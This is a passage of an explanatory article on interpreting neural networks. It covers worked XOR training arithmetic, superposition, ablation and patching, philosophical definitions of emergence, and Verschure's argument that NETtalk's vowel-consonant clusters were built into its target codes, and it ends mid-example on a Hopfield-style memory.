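# Interpreting neural networks and telling emergent structure from designed structure

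## Neural networks and what it means to interpret one

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Researchers in the 1980s called such systems connectionist, and today's language models and image classifiers belong to the same family. Developers write the procedure that trains a network, but not the mechanism that training produces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability is the effort to find out what a network has learned and how it works. Analysts who look inside trained networks often find orderly structure, such as categories, rules and apparent plans, and must then work out where it came from.

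### A small network in numbers

Each unit in a network holds a number, its activation, and each connection carries a positive or negative weight. The influence of one unit on another is the sender's activation multiplied by the connection's weight. The receiving unit adds up these influences and passes the sum through an activation function. The simplest is a step function, which sets the unit's activation to 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and to 0 otherwise. Input units receive their values from outside, output units give the answer, and hidden units lie in between.

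"Exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two statements, p and q, is true. A network with only input and output units cannot compute it, whatever its weights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* traces this result to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969. A network with two hidden units, A and B, can compute it. Both units receive p and q through weights of 1, but A has a threshold of 0.5 and B a threshold of 1.5. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives A through a weight of 1 and B through a weight of −1.

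| p | q | A | B | Sum at output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A person chose these weights, whereas training starts from random ones. Suppose the weight from p to A is 0.5, from p to B −0.4, from A to the output 0.6, and from B to the output −0.1. Training also needs a smooth activation function, because a step has no slope to follow. Each unit therefore now uses the S-shaped sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), and all thresholds are zero for simplicity. For the input p = 1, q = 0, unit A takes the value 0.62 and unit B the value 0.40. The sum at the output is 0.6 × 0.62 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.33, which the sigmoid turns into 0.58. The correct answer is 1, so the error is 0.42.

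Gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a connection into the output unit, the change is the learning rate × the error × the sender's activation. This formula holds for cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for yes-or-no outputs. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from A to the output grows by 0.5 × 0.42 × 0.62 = 0.13, to 0.73. Backpropagation then calculates A's contribution to the error by multiplying the error by A's old outgoing weight (0.6) and the slope of A's sigmoid at that point (0.235). The weight from p to A therefore grows by 0.03, to 0.53. Once the other weights have changed in the same way, the same input produces 0.61 instead of 0.58. Training repeats this over many examples, typically for hundreds of thousands of rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*.

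A transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, has the same parts arranged differently. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token's position has its own long list of activations, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to that list without replacing it: new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network with a hidden layer, much like the one above, and it works on each position separately. Attention carries information between positions. For each text, the network computes how much each position draws on each of the others, whereas the connections in the small example stay fixed after training. Barez and colleagues note that because the outputs are added together, analysts can break the computation down into the contributions of individual components.

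### Assigned and unassigned meanings

The parts of a conventional program have meanings because someone assigned them. Such programs work on symbols, which are discrete tokens that stand for something and combine with other tokens by rules. *Language Writ Large* (2024) describes computation as the manipulation of arbitrarily shaped tokens by rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes, not on what they refer to. For example, a program could take any sentence of the form "p and q" and return p. It would shorten "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower" to "Fred likes broccoli" without any access to Fred or to broccoli. A reader can find out what a token stands for by asking the programmer or checking the documentation.

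A modeller who builds a network usually assigns meanings only to its input and output units. In an animal classifier, one input unit might stand for "has hooves" and one output unit for "horse", while the hidden units start with random weights and no meaning. Exceptions include the interactive activation models of James McClelland and David Rumelhart. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the units in these models typically have fixed meanings and the weights are hard-wired.

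The same label can therefore have a different basis in two identical networks. In the hand-built network above, A means "at least one is true" because its designer chose the weights for that purpose. If training had produced the same weights, the label would fit just as well, but it would be an analyst's hypothesis, since nobody would have designed A for that purpose.

### Representations, features and superposition

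A representation is local if a single unit stands for a single thing, as in the proverbial "grandmother neuron" that fires only at the thought of one's grandmother. It is distributed if a pattern of activity across many units represents the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, represented vowels and consonants with two characteristic patterns across all its hidden units, rather than with a separate unit for each. Connectionist training usually produces such patterns. Paul Smolensky uses the term "subsymbol" for the activity of one unit in such a pattern.

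In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes two kinds of distributed representation, composition and superposition. The input to the animal classifier uses composition. It represents a horse as a pattern over many units, but each unit still stands for one characteristic. Explaining superposition requires a few more terms.

The activations of a layer are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so two units with activations 0.2 and 0.7 give a point on a plane. A direction in this activation space is a fixed mixture of units. A feature is a property of the input, such as redness or positive sentiment, that a unit or direction is thought to represent. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers also use "feature" for the internal component, and they recommend the philosophers' distinction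 between the vehicle of a representation (the unit or direction) and its content (the property). The content sense is also hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered defining features as the properties that humans can understand, but decided against it because a network might learn a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They preferred, with some hesitation, the properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

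Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single unit and two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). The unit's activation is the first feature minus the second, so 1 indicates the first feature, −1 the second and 0 neither. The code fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out and the activation is again 0. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variance in each feature. The best purely linear decoder recovers half of the variance, however rare the features are.

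Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn to store more features than it has dimensions without being designed to. They trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important in one dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

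Superposition would explain why many units in large networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, but other explanations are possible. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features at right angles are rotated together by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features even though the features do not overlap. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

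### Ablation and activation patching

Observation shows which internal states accompany which inputs. To learn what a state contributes, researchers change it and watch the output. This is called a causal intervention, and there are two basic kinds.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation, either with zero or with its average over many inputs. Setting B to zero in the hand-built network changes the output for p = 1, q = 1 from 0 to 1 and leaves the other three outputs unchanged. The network now computes ordinary "or", so B evidently suppresses the output when both statements are true.

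Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it took on a different input. For example, we can run the hand-built network on p = 1, q = 0 and save the activations, then run it on p = 1, q = 1 but overwrite B with its saved value of 0. The output becomes 1, as in the saved run. Patching A instead changes nothing, because A is 1 in both runs. B therefore carries the difference between these two inputs.

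What a patch can reveal depends on the choice of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" helps locate the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt helps locate the parts that register the language.

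The direction of the patch matters too. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. Restoring one component has no effect if the behaviour needs two together, and disrupting one has no effect if either is enough. These cases, from Heimersheim and Nanda, show that an unchanged output does not imply that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, says it does. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup components in real language models, which take over when another component fails and so make the original look less important than it was. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023)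 found that different ways of corrupting the input and scoring the result could also lead to different interpretations.

### Three questions under one name

Interpreting a neural network can mean explaining what it does, what its internal states represent, or the procedure it uses to reach its answers. Researchers do not always distinguish these explanations, although evidence for one may provide little support for the others.

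An observer can record what a network does, meaning its inputs and outputs, without looking inside it, but this record doesn't determine how the network produces those outputs. For example, exclusive or has another solution with two hidden units, in which A is active for "p without q", B is active for "q without p", and the output unit is active if either of them is. This network's outputs match those in the table on all four inputs, but it has no unit for "both".

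It is harder to determine what internal states represent. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes one definition from Freiesleben, under which a part of a model represents a concept if two conditions are both met: the part is active when the concept appears in the input, and manipulating the part changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction. The second condition excludes parts that correlate with a concept but have no effect on the prediction. Suppose the hand-built network had a third hidden unit that copied p but had an outgoing weight of zero. An analyst could read p off that unit perfectly, but the unit would contribute nothing to any answer.

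The procedure is the sequence of steps from input to output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly separates algorithmic from representational interpretability. A correct answer is weak evidence about the procedure that produced it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap round as on a clock face. People might do such sums by simple carrying, but the network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

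### Four sources of apparent structure

A category or rule that an analyst finds inside a network may have come from any of four places. One is the encoding, the scheme the designer used to turn words, images or moves into numbers. Some researchers have trained networks on word codes that record sensory and motor features of the things the words name. Those networks judged grammar well even for unfamiliar words, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that the grammatical categories were already hidden in the codes.

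A network's structure can also come from its training data. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A finger detector in such a model would reflect how people photograph their catch.

Structure may also come from the analyst's method. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the network under study as sums of a few directions, which an analyst can label. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the directions come from the network under study.

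The remaining source is the network's own learned computation, and the Fourier strategy is a good candidate for structure that arose this way. Most interpretive claims assume this source, which an intervention alone cannot confirm. Ablation may show that a network uses a category, but a category already present in the input codes can affect the output in the same way as one the network learned during training.

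## Emergent, designed and submergent properties

Researchers often call a structure emergent when it seems to come from a network's own learning rather than from its designer. But the word has several meanings, and most of them don't depend on where a property came from. Damper's *Emergence and Levels of Abstraction* cites Quinlan's complaint that it is hard to tell what connectionists mean by "emergent properties". Sometimes they mean that a network did something counterintuitive or unpredictable. At other times they mean particular abilities, such as generalising to new cases or working only somewhat less well after damage.

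### Six definitions

In *Thoughts on emergence* (1990), a post to an online discussion group, the philosopher David Chalmers considered six definitions of emergence, starting with two extremes. Under the first, a property is emergent only if nobody could deduce it from the system's low-level properties, however sophisticated the deduction. Chalmers saw no evidence for such properties, except perhaps in the case of consciousness. Under the second, a property is emergent if the whole system has it and none of the parts does. He thought this too broad to be interesting, because it covers filing cabinets, decks of cards and exclusive-or gates. Some scientists still use the broad definition. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to computer science, adopts it and classes mass and volume as not emergent, because the value for the whole is the sum of the values for the parts.

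Chalmers looked for a definition of emergence between these extremes, and first tried "deducible but not reducible". Psychological laws might fit this description, since a universe without protons and electrons could still contain learning and memory. But "reduction" is almost as unclear as "emergence", and the definition seemed to fit the wrong set of cases. He then proposed that emergent properties are interesting, non-obvious consequences of low-level properties. That would include a COBOL program's calculations, which follow from the computer's circuits in ways that are hard to see. Yet these calculations felt much less emergent to him than the behaviour of a connectionist network, because a programmer had put all the complexity in.

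His fifth definition requires complex, interesting function to result from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways, which excludes COBOL. He describes this as "something stupid buys you something smart". The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules don't mention movement, but they produce patterns called gliders that travel across the grid.

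Douglas Hofstadter's operating-system example does not fit that definition. A computer shared by many people became overloaded once about 35 of them were using it, but operating systems are too complicated to count as simple mechanisms combined in simple ways. Because the number 35 was not part of the design, Chalmers added a sixth definition, under which emergent properties are interesting properties of a designed system that were not among the designer's goals. He preferred to combine the last two definitions, using the sixth for the whole class of emergent properties and the fifth, which requires simplicity, for the core cases.

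### Goals and observers

Whether a property counts as emergent under the sixth definition depends on which goals we attribute to the designer. Chalmers illustrated this with evolution, which has no designer, though people readily describe it as if it had one. Intelligence is emergent if the goal is for genes to replicate or for organisms to survive, but not if the goal is to produce strong, fast and intelligent organisms. Similarly, a language model's ability to translate is emergent relative to the goal of predicting the next word, but not relative to the goal of building a useful assistant.

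Chalmers also held that emergence depends partly on the observer, since people differ in what they find interesting or non-obvious. A property can therefore stop being emergent even if the system doesn't change. Taken literally, this means gliders would stop being emergent once people got used to them.

Damper uses Zipf's law to show that surprise can be misleading. The law is that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common. Zipf thought this must reflect an intelligent principle of least effort. Mandelbrot then showed that a "language" produced by striking typewriter keys at random follows the same law, and Li later gave a simple proof using elementary probability theory. Damper concludes that surprise is a poor basis for defining emergence. He also reports John Holland's view that von Neumann's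 self-reproducing machine is still a great example of emergence, even though we now know in detail how it works.

The same caution applies to neural networks. We can learn something about an analyst's expectations from their surprise at finding a category in a hidden layer, but almost nothing about where the category came from.

Defining emergence by the designer's goals avoids this problem but creates another. The designers of the fish classifiers described earlier presumably did not want a finger detector, so the detector counts as emergent, although it came from the training data. Unintended properties can also come from the designer's encoding. Verschure argues in *Connectionist explanation* that models such as NETtalk still depended completely on a symbolic description, despite connectionists' emphasis on emergent behaviour. We therefore need another category besides "designed" and "emergent".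 A built-in property is a regularity that was already present in the encoding or the training data, whether or not anyone had noticed or intended it.

### Weak and strong emergence

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed calling a property weakly emergent if the only way to derive it from the system's underlying dynamics is to simulate the system. This definition depends on neither surprise nor goals. In the Game of Life, for example, we generally find out what the grid will look like after a thousand steps by running all of them. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, suggests that, similarly, training a neural network may be the only way to find out which abilities it will acquire.

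Part of his evidence is an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single starting weight by about 0.0000000001 could affect the result as much as choosing all of the starting weights again. This suggests that the details of a trained network are very hard to predict. It is weaker evidence that the network's abilities are unpredictable, because networks with different starting weights often learn to do the same task.

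Chalmers returned to the subject in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006), where he calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He calls it weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Bedau defines weak emergence formally, by which derivations exist, while Chalmers's definition depends on what someone expects. Neither kind of weak emergence prevents us from explaining a system by its parts. In *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024), Kim accordingly classes the predictive capacity of neural networks as weakly emergent and treats this as compatible with a reductionist explanation.

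### One property under each definition

These definitions give different answers even for one well-understood property, the strategy based on Fourier transforms that the small transformer learned for modular addition.

| Definition | Is the Fourier strategy emergent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible to deduce from the lower level (strong emergence) | No | Researchers worked it out by studying the network |
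| Present in the whole but in none of the parts | Yes | No single unit carries out the whole strategy |
| Deducible but not reducible | Unclear | Different weights could implement the same strategy, but philosophers disagree about whether that prevents reduction |
| Interesting and non-obvious (close to Chalmers's weak emergence) | Yes, at first | People might expect simple carrying, but the strategy is less surprising once they know about it |
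| Simple mechanisms combined in simple ways | Depends on what counts as the mechanism | The units and the training procedure are simple, but the trained weights may not be |
| Not among the designer's goals | Yes, if the goal was correct sums | Any method that gave the right answers would have met that goal |
| Derivable only by simulation (Bedau's weak emergence) | Unclear | Someone might find a way to predict the strategy without training the network |

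Chalmers's contrast between connectionist networks and COBOL programs is difficult to apply to trained networks. He regarded connectionist networks as simple in both mechanism and organisation. This is a fair description of a network before training, but a trained network may have weights as intricately organised as a program's circuits, even though no programmer chose them. We could still call the system simple by counting the training procedure as the mechanism, but training also needs data, and the data may already contain the structure in question.

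The network's ability to give correct sums is emergent in the broadest sense, because no single unit has that ability. But it is a designed property under the definition based on goals, because it is what the designers wanted.

### The word "submergent"

"Submergent" has no settled use in neural network research. In other fields it describes plants that grow under water and coastlines that the sea has covered. *Types and Forms of Emergence* traces "emerge" to a Latin verb for rising out of water, so a natural counterpart to an emergent property would be one that sinks out of sight.

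The nearest technical term to "submergent" is "dissolvence". *Emergence and Dissolvence in the Self-organisation of Complex Systems* (2000) introduced it for what components lose when they join a larger system. For example, when atoms form a molecule, their outer electrons no longer belong to individual atoms. Dissolvence is a counterpart to emergence, but it concerns the freedom of the parts and doesn't help identify where a structure came from.

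A submergent property could be one that someone puts in at the start, that disappears from view in the weights, and that an analyst later rediscovers, though this is a suggested definition, not an established one. For example, a designer might give every noun an input code with a 1 in the same position. Training may then spread that position's influence over many weights. An analyst who later finds a direction in activation space that separates nouns from verbs could easily conclude that the network had discovered nouns.

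On this reading, a submergent property is a kind of built-in property, so the term "built-in" is enough. It would not be the opposite of an emergent property. If the designer used those codes for convenience and had no interest in grammar, the noun category would also meet the definition based on the designer's goals.

### Whether "emergent" explains anything

The computer designer W. Daniel Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, objected that the concept of emergence does not by itself help anyone build an intelligent system or understand why one would work. He saw the appeal of the idea that a large enough network would spontaneously begin to think, since people could then build intelligence without first understanding it. He also suspected that some people liked the idea because its obscurity let them believe in physical causes while maintaining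 that a reductionist explanation of thought was impossible.

Hillis was open to emergent intelligence and believed that symbolic thought might be an emergent property. He turned to questions that experiments could answer, such as how much storage an intelligent machine would need. He estimated a billion bits, give or take a factor of 100, from sketchy data on human memory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar objection in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*. He argued that calling intelligence emergent adds no prediction to the claim that it results from neurons firing. He accepted the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it.

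In *Emergence in Cognitive Science*, the psychologist James McClelland (2010) defended the term "emergence" as a name for the main alternative to symbolic theories of the mind. In his view, symbols and rules are often approximate descriptions of what simpler processes produce. This claim is substantive because it denies that the mind must store each rule or category as a separate item.

He gives mechanisms for his examples. In one network, built by David Rumelhart, the weights recorded how often features such as ovens, beds and sofas occurred together in rooms that Rumelhart and his secretary knew. Activating "oven" and "sink" could make the network settle into a pattern typical of kitchens, although it stored no separate kitchen schema. The categories were also flexible. For example, a sofa fitted a bedroom pattern better than a kitchen pattern.

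The room network also shows how an emergent property can be built in. The kitchen pattern is emergent in McClelland's sense because it arises from interactions among simple units, but the regularities behind it came from real rooms that people had described to the network. The term therefore applies to how the network represents a kitchen, not to the origin of the category.

McClelland accepts part of Hillis's earlier argument, though he does not discuss Hillis. A modeller may specify the starting weights, the learning rule and every training experience, and still not fully understand the patterns that result. The objection is therefore strong when someone uses "emergent" in place of a mechanism, but much weaker when they also supply a mechanism.

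Explaining the mechanism behind an apparently emergent property can even make it seem less emergent. In *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, Humphreys discusses image classifiers whose internal representations researchers had mapped back to pixels. The first layer appeared to represent edges, and the next layer combinations of edges. In his view, seeing how each layer built on the previous one undermined the original impression of emergence. He leaves open whether the readable representations were artefacts of the mapping.

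### Sudden abilities in language models

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used "emergent" in a further sense, for abilities that smaller language models lack and larger ones have. Their reason was that performance on some tasks seemed to stay near chance and then rise abruptly as models grew, so researchers could not forecast it from smaller models. Researchers can usually forecast a model's error at predicting text this way, because that error falls along a smooth curve. The definition depends only on how an ability varies with size, not on whether anyone wanted the ability or whether the training data contained examples of it.

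Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric could create the jump. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a completely correct answer is then p^L, which stays close to zero until p is high. The average number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises.

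The following figures are invented to show the effect. The answer has ten tokens, and the loss per token halves with each tenfold increase in model size. Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of p, so p = e^(−loss).

| Relative model size | Loss per token | Chance that a given token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% | 8.0 |
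| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |

On a test of 100 questions that gives no credit for partly correct answers, the two smallest models would almost certainly score zero. The ability would seem to appear suddenly at the larger sizes, even though the number of wrong tokens had been falling all along.

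This argument weakens the claim that such abilities are unpredictable, but it does not show that they are unreal. A person who needs a correct sum has little use for one with three wrong digits. Havlík similarly argues that a different metric would not change the fact that the model had acquired the ability. He also cites Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2025), who plotted performance against training loss instead of model size. On certain tasks, models performed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained with continuous metrics. If they are right, the choice of metric cannot explain every jump in performance.

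Sheng Lu and colleagues (2024) attributed the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (a model's use of examples in its prompt). Havlík objects that the prompt is an integral part of how a network operates, and that nothing at the level of individual units separates instructions and examples from the rest of the input. Researchers can still test how far an ability depends on the examples by removing them from the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged.

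Havlík rejects size as the defining criterion of emergence. He points to grokking, in which a network of fixed size first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begins to generalise to new ones. He argues that the abilities of neural networks are genuinely emergent because the network as a whole has them, no single neuron does, and nobody can deduce them from the behaviour of individual neurons.

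The first two of these conditions amount to the definition that Chalmers found too broad, and they would make even a network's intended abilities emergent. Only the claim about deduction makes Havlík's position stronger than that definition. That claim does not hold for every network, since researchers explained how the modular addition network generalises, but it may hold for much larger ones.

David Krakauer and colleagues use a stricter definition in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). They call a system's novel higher-level properties emergent if we can describe them by replacing its detailed mechanisms with fewer variables. By this standard, a jump on a graph is not enough, because someone must also find the simpler description. The Fourier strategy is a plausible candidate because it replaces a long list of weights with a short procedure.

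Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which they associate with using such capabilities to solve problems faster and with fewer resources. A model that gained new abilities only by growing larger and using more resources would not necessarily be more intelligent in their sense.

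## Structure put in by the designer's encoding

A category that a designer built into a network's codes can look like one the network learned. Verschure argued that this happened with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. His claim is easy to check because NETtalk's codes fit on two pages.

### How NETtalk worked

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) built the network to turn letters into phonemes, the elementary sounds of a language. It reads text through a window seven letters wide and gives the phoneme for the middle letter. The other six letters provide context, which matters because English spelling is irregular. For example, the "a" is long in "gave" but not in "have".

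Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, exactly one of which is active, to indicate a letter, a punctuation mark or a word boundary. These 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units stand for articulatory features, such as voicing or where in the mouth a speaker forms the sound. The other five stand for stress and syllable boundaries. The network's 18,629 adjustable numbers are 18,320 weights (203 × 80 + 80 × 26) and one threshold for each of the 309 units. This total leaves no weights for direct connections from input to output, so information about a letter can reach the output only through the hidden layer.

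The target for each phoneme was a pattern over the articulatory units, such as "stop, labial, voiced" for the "b" in "bet". According to Verschure, the designers took this coding from DECtalk, a commercial speech program based on symbolic rules. Backpropagation adjusted the weights after every word to bring the output closer to the target. Sejnowski and Rosenberg scored the network by comparing its output with every phoneme's code and counting the nearest one as its answer. The codes therefore affected both what the network learned and how its designers judged it.

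One training text was a transcript of 1,024 words of informal speech by a first-grader. The weights started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3. After 50 passes through the text, the network got 95% of the phonemes right. Without further training, it got 78% of the phonemes right on the next 439 words from the same child. Verschure gives these figures as percentages of words, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg counted phonemes, which is a more lenient measure. If errors were independent, the network would pronounce about 77% of five-phoneme words perfectly at 95% phoneme accuracy, and about 29% at 78% accuracy.

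The network learned to separate vowels from consonants early in training, but at first it produced one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, which sounded like babbling. Later it rarely confused the two groups, and it mostly made mistakes between similar sounds, such as the "th" in "thesis" and the "th" in "these".

### Vowels and consonants in the hidden layer

*Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) describes how researchers looked for order in the hidden layer. For each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as "c" pronounced as /k/, they presented all the words that contained it and calculated the average activity of each of the 80 hidden units. Typically about 15 units were highly active. The averages gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space, and the researchers used cluster analysis to group the points by how close together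 they were.

The vowels and consonants formed separate groups. The vowel points grouped by letter, so all the pronunciations of "a" were together, as were all those of "e". The consonants grouped mainly by sound. For example, the points for /p/ and /b/ were very close, as were the points for all the spellings that produce /k/. The arrangement of the vowels appeared in every network the researchers analysed, whatever its starting weights, while the arrangement of the consonants varied more.

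Churchland and Sejnowski concluded that this organisation was "not programmed or coded into the network; it is found by the network". They used NETtalk to argue that a system could learn a complex task without symbols or rules for manipulating them. They also suggested that networks might generally organise themselves into groups with subgroups inside them. They acknowledged that the designers had imposed an organisation on the input and output layers, but maintained that the network had to create new representations between them.

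### The distinction in the training targets

Sejnowski and Rosenberg had listed the phoneme codes in alphabetical order. Verschure sorted the same list into vowels and consonants, which makes the pattern much easier to see. These are ten of his 51 rows:

| Sound | Group | Features in the target code |
|---|---|---|
| "a" in "father" | Vowel | Central 2, Low, Tensed |
| first "e" in "Pete" | Vowel | Front 1, High, Tensed |
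| "u" in "lute" | Vowel | Back 2, High, Tensed |
| "a" in "bat" | Vowel | Front 2, Low |
| "ou" in "bought" | Vowel | Velar, Medium, Unvoiced |
| "b" in "bet" | Consonant | Stop, Labial, Voiced |
| "p" in "pet" | Consonant | Stop, Labial, Unvoiced |
| "n" in "net" | Consonant | Nasal, Alveolar, Voiced |
| "s" in "sit" | Consonant | Fricative, Alveolar, Unvoiced |
| "c" in "logic" | Consonant | Front 1, Front 2, High |

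The full tables contain 17 vowels, 34 consonants and 24 feature labels. Only eight labels occur in both vowels and consonants, and each of those occurs mainly in one group. "Voiced", for example, occurs in 21 consonants and one vowel. Only four symbols use a label that is more typical of the other group. Verschure counts only one of these, the "c" in "logic", as a real violation, because it is coded entirely with vowel features.

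The rule that a sound is a vowel if its code contains "High", "Medium" or "Low" correctly classifies all 17 vowels and 33 of the 34 consonants. These labels describe vowel height, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg list among the kinds of feature in their code. The designers had therefore given the network targets that already separated vowels from consonants, with one exception.

Verschure's counts may understate how much the codes overlap. His tables use 24 labels, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg report only 21 articulatory units, so some labels can't have had a unit of their own. "Unvoiced" might simply mean that the unit for voicing is off, and a consonant label such as "Labial" might refer to the same unit as a vowel label such as "Front 1". The height rule would still work, as long as the consonants did not use the height units under other names.

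The codes also explain how the distinction reached the hidden layer. Each output unit responds to a weighted sum of hidden activations, so the network can activate the "High" unit at the right times only if a flat boundary separates the hidden activations for high sounds from the rest. The same is true of "Medium" and "Low". Any network that reproduced these targets accurately would therefore have had the difference between vowels and consonants in its hidden activations. This made two neat clusters likely, though not guaranteed. Similarly, the hidden patterns for /p/ and /b/, whose target codes differ only in voicing, were close together.

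Verschure uses the same point to explain why different networks produced the same clusters. The networks had different starting weights but the same targets. Retraining from new starting weights can show that a result wasn't due to luck, but not that it was independent of the codes.

The vowel–consonant distinction in NETtalk is therefore built in. Verschure accepts that analysing a trained network can reveal a regularity its designers had not noticed. He adds that analysing the codes directly would have been more efficient, and that any introductory phonetics text describes vowels and consonants with different features.

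### Two networks without symbolic inputs

Verschure compared NETtalk with a network that R. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained in 1988 to classify sonar echoes as coming from a metal cylinder or a rock. Its inputs were measurements of an echo's frequency spectrum, not codes for letters. With 24 hidden units, it reached 99.8% accuracy, according to Verschure. Gorman and Sejnowski expected to label the hidden units, as in NETtalk, but found that a single unit could encode several features and even several strategies at once. Verschure inferred that symbolic categories appear in a hidden layer only when the designer has already described the task in symbols.

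This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two networks differ in too many ways. The sonar network's inputs were not symbolic, but its outputs were, and its high accuracy means the difference between rocks and cylinders must have been recoverable from its hidden layer. Its targets contained one distinction instead of dozens, so there was no reason to expect anything like NETtalk's subgroups. The finding that Verschure quotes also concerns single hidden units, whereas NETtalk's clusters were patterns across all 80.

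Churchland and Sejnowski describe another network that is harder to reconcile with Verschure's view. Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski trained it to calculate from shaded images how strongly a surface curved and in which direction. Its input units imitated cells on the path from the eye to the visual cortex. After training, the hidden units responded best to bars and edges at particular angles, much like certain cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. The design of the input units or the choice of images may have encouraged this result, but the hidden units had not simply copied the designer's output categories, which did not include bars or edges.

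An analyst who recorded only what these hidden units responded to would probably have called them edge detectors, although the network used them to calculate curvature. Churchland and Sejnowski concluded that a unit's function becomes clear only when we also examine what it affects. The same caution applies to NETtalk's clusters, which researchers found by recording the hidden units' responses.

### A memory for three patterns

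Some philosophers, including Paul Churchland, placed the difference between networks and symbolic programs in the weights, not in the activity of the hidden units. Verschure answered them with a small model of Donald Duck's memory for his three nephews. It has eight units, all connected to one another, and each nephew is a pattern of +1s and −1s:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
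| Louie (L) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dewey (D) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Huey (H) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Verschure trained the model with an error-correcting rule, but a simpler rule makes the mathematics visible. For each nephew, multiply the activities of two units and add the result to the weight between them. The weight between units 1 and 2 is then 1 × 1 for Louie, plus 1 × 1 for Dewey, plus 1 × (−1) for Huey, which makes 1. In this simpler version, each unit also has a connection to itself, with a weight of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The eight weights into unit 1 are therefore 3, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 and −3. Written as a matrix, the complete set of weights is a sum of three "outer products":

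W = LLᵀ + DDᵀ + HHᵀ

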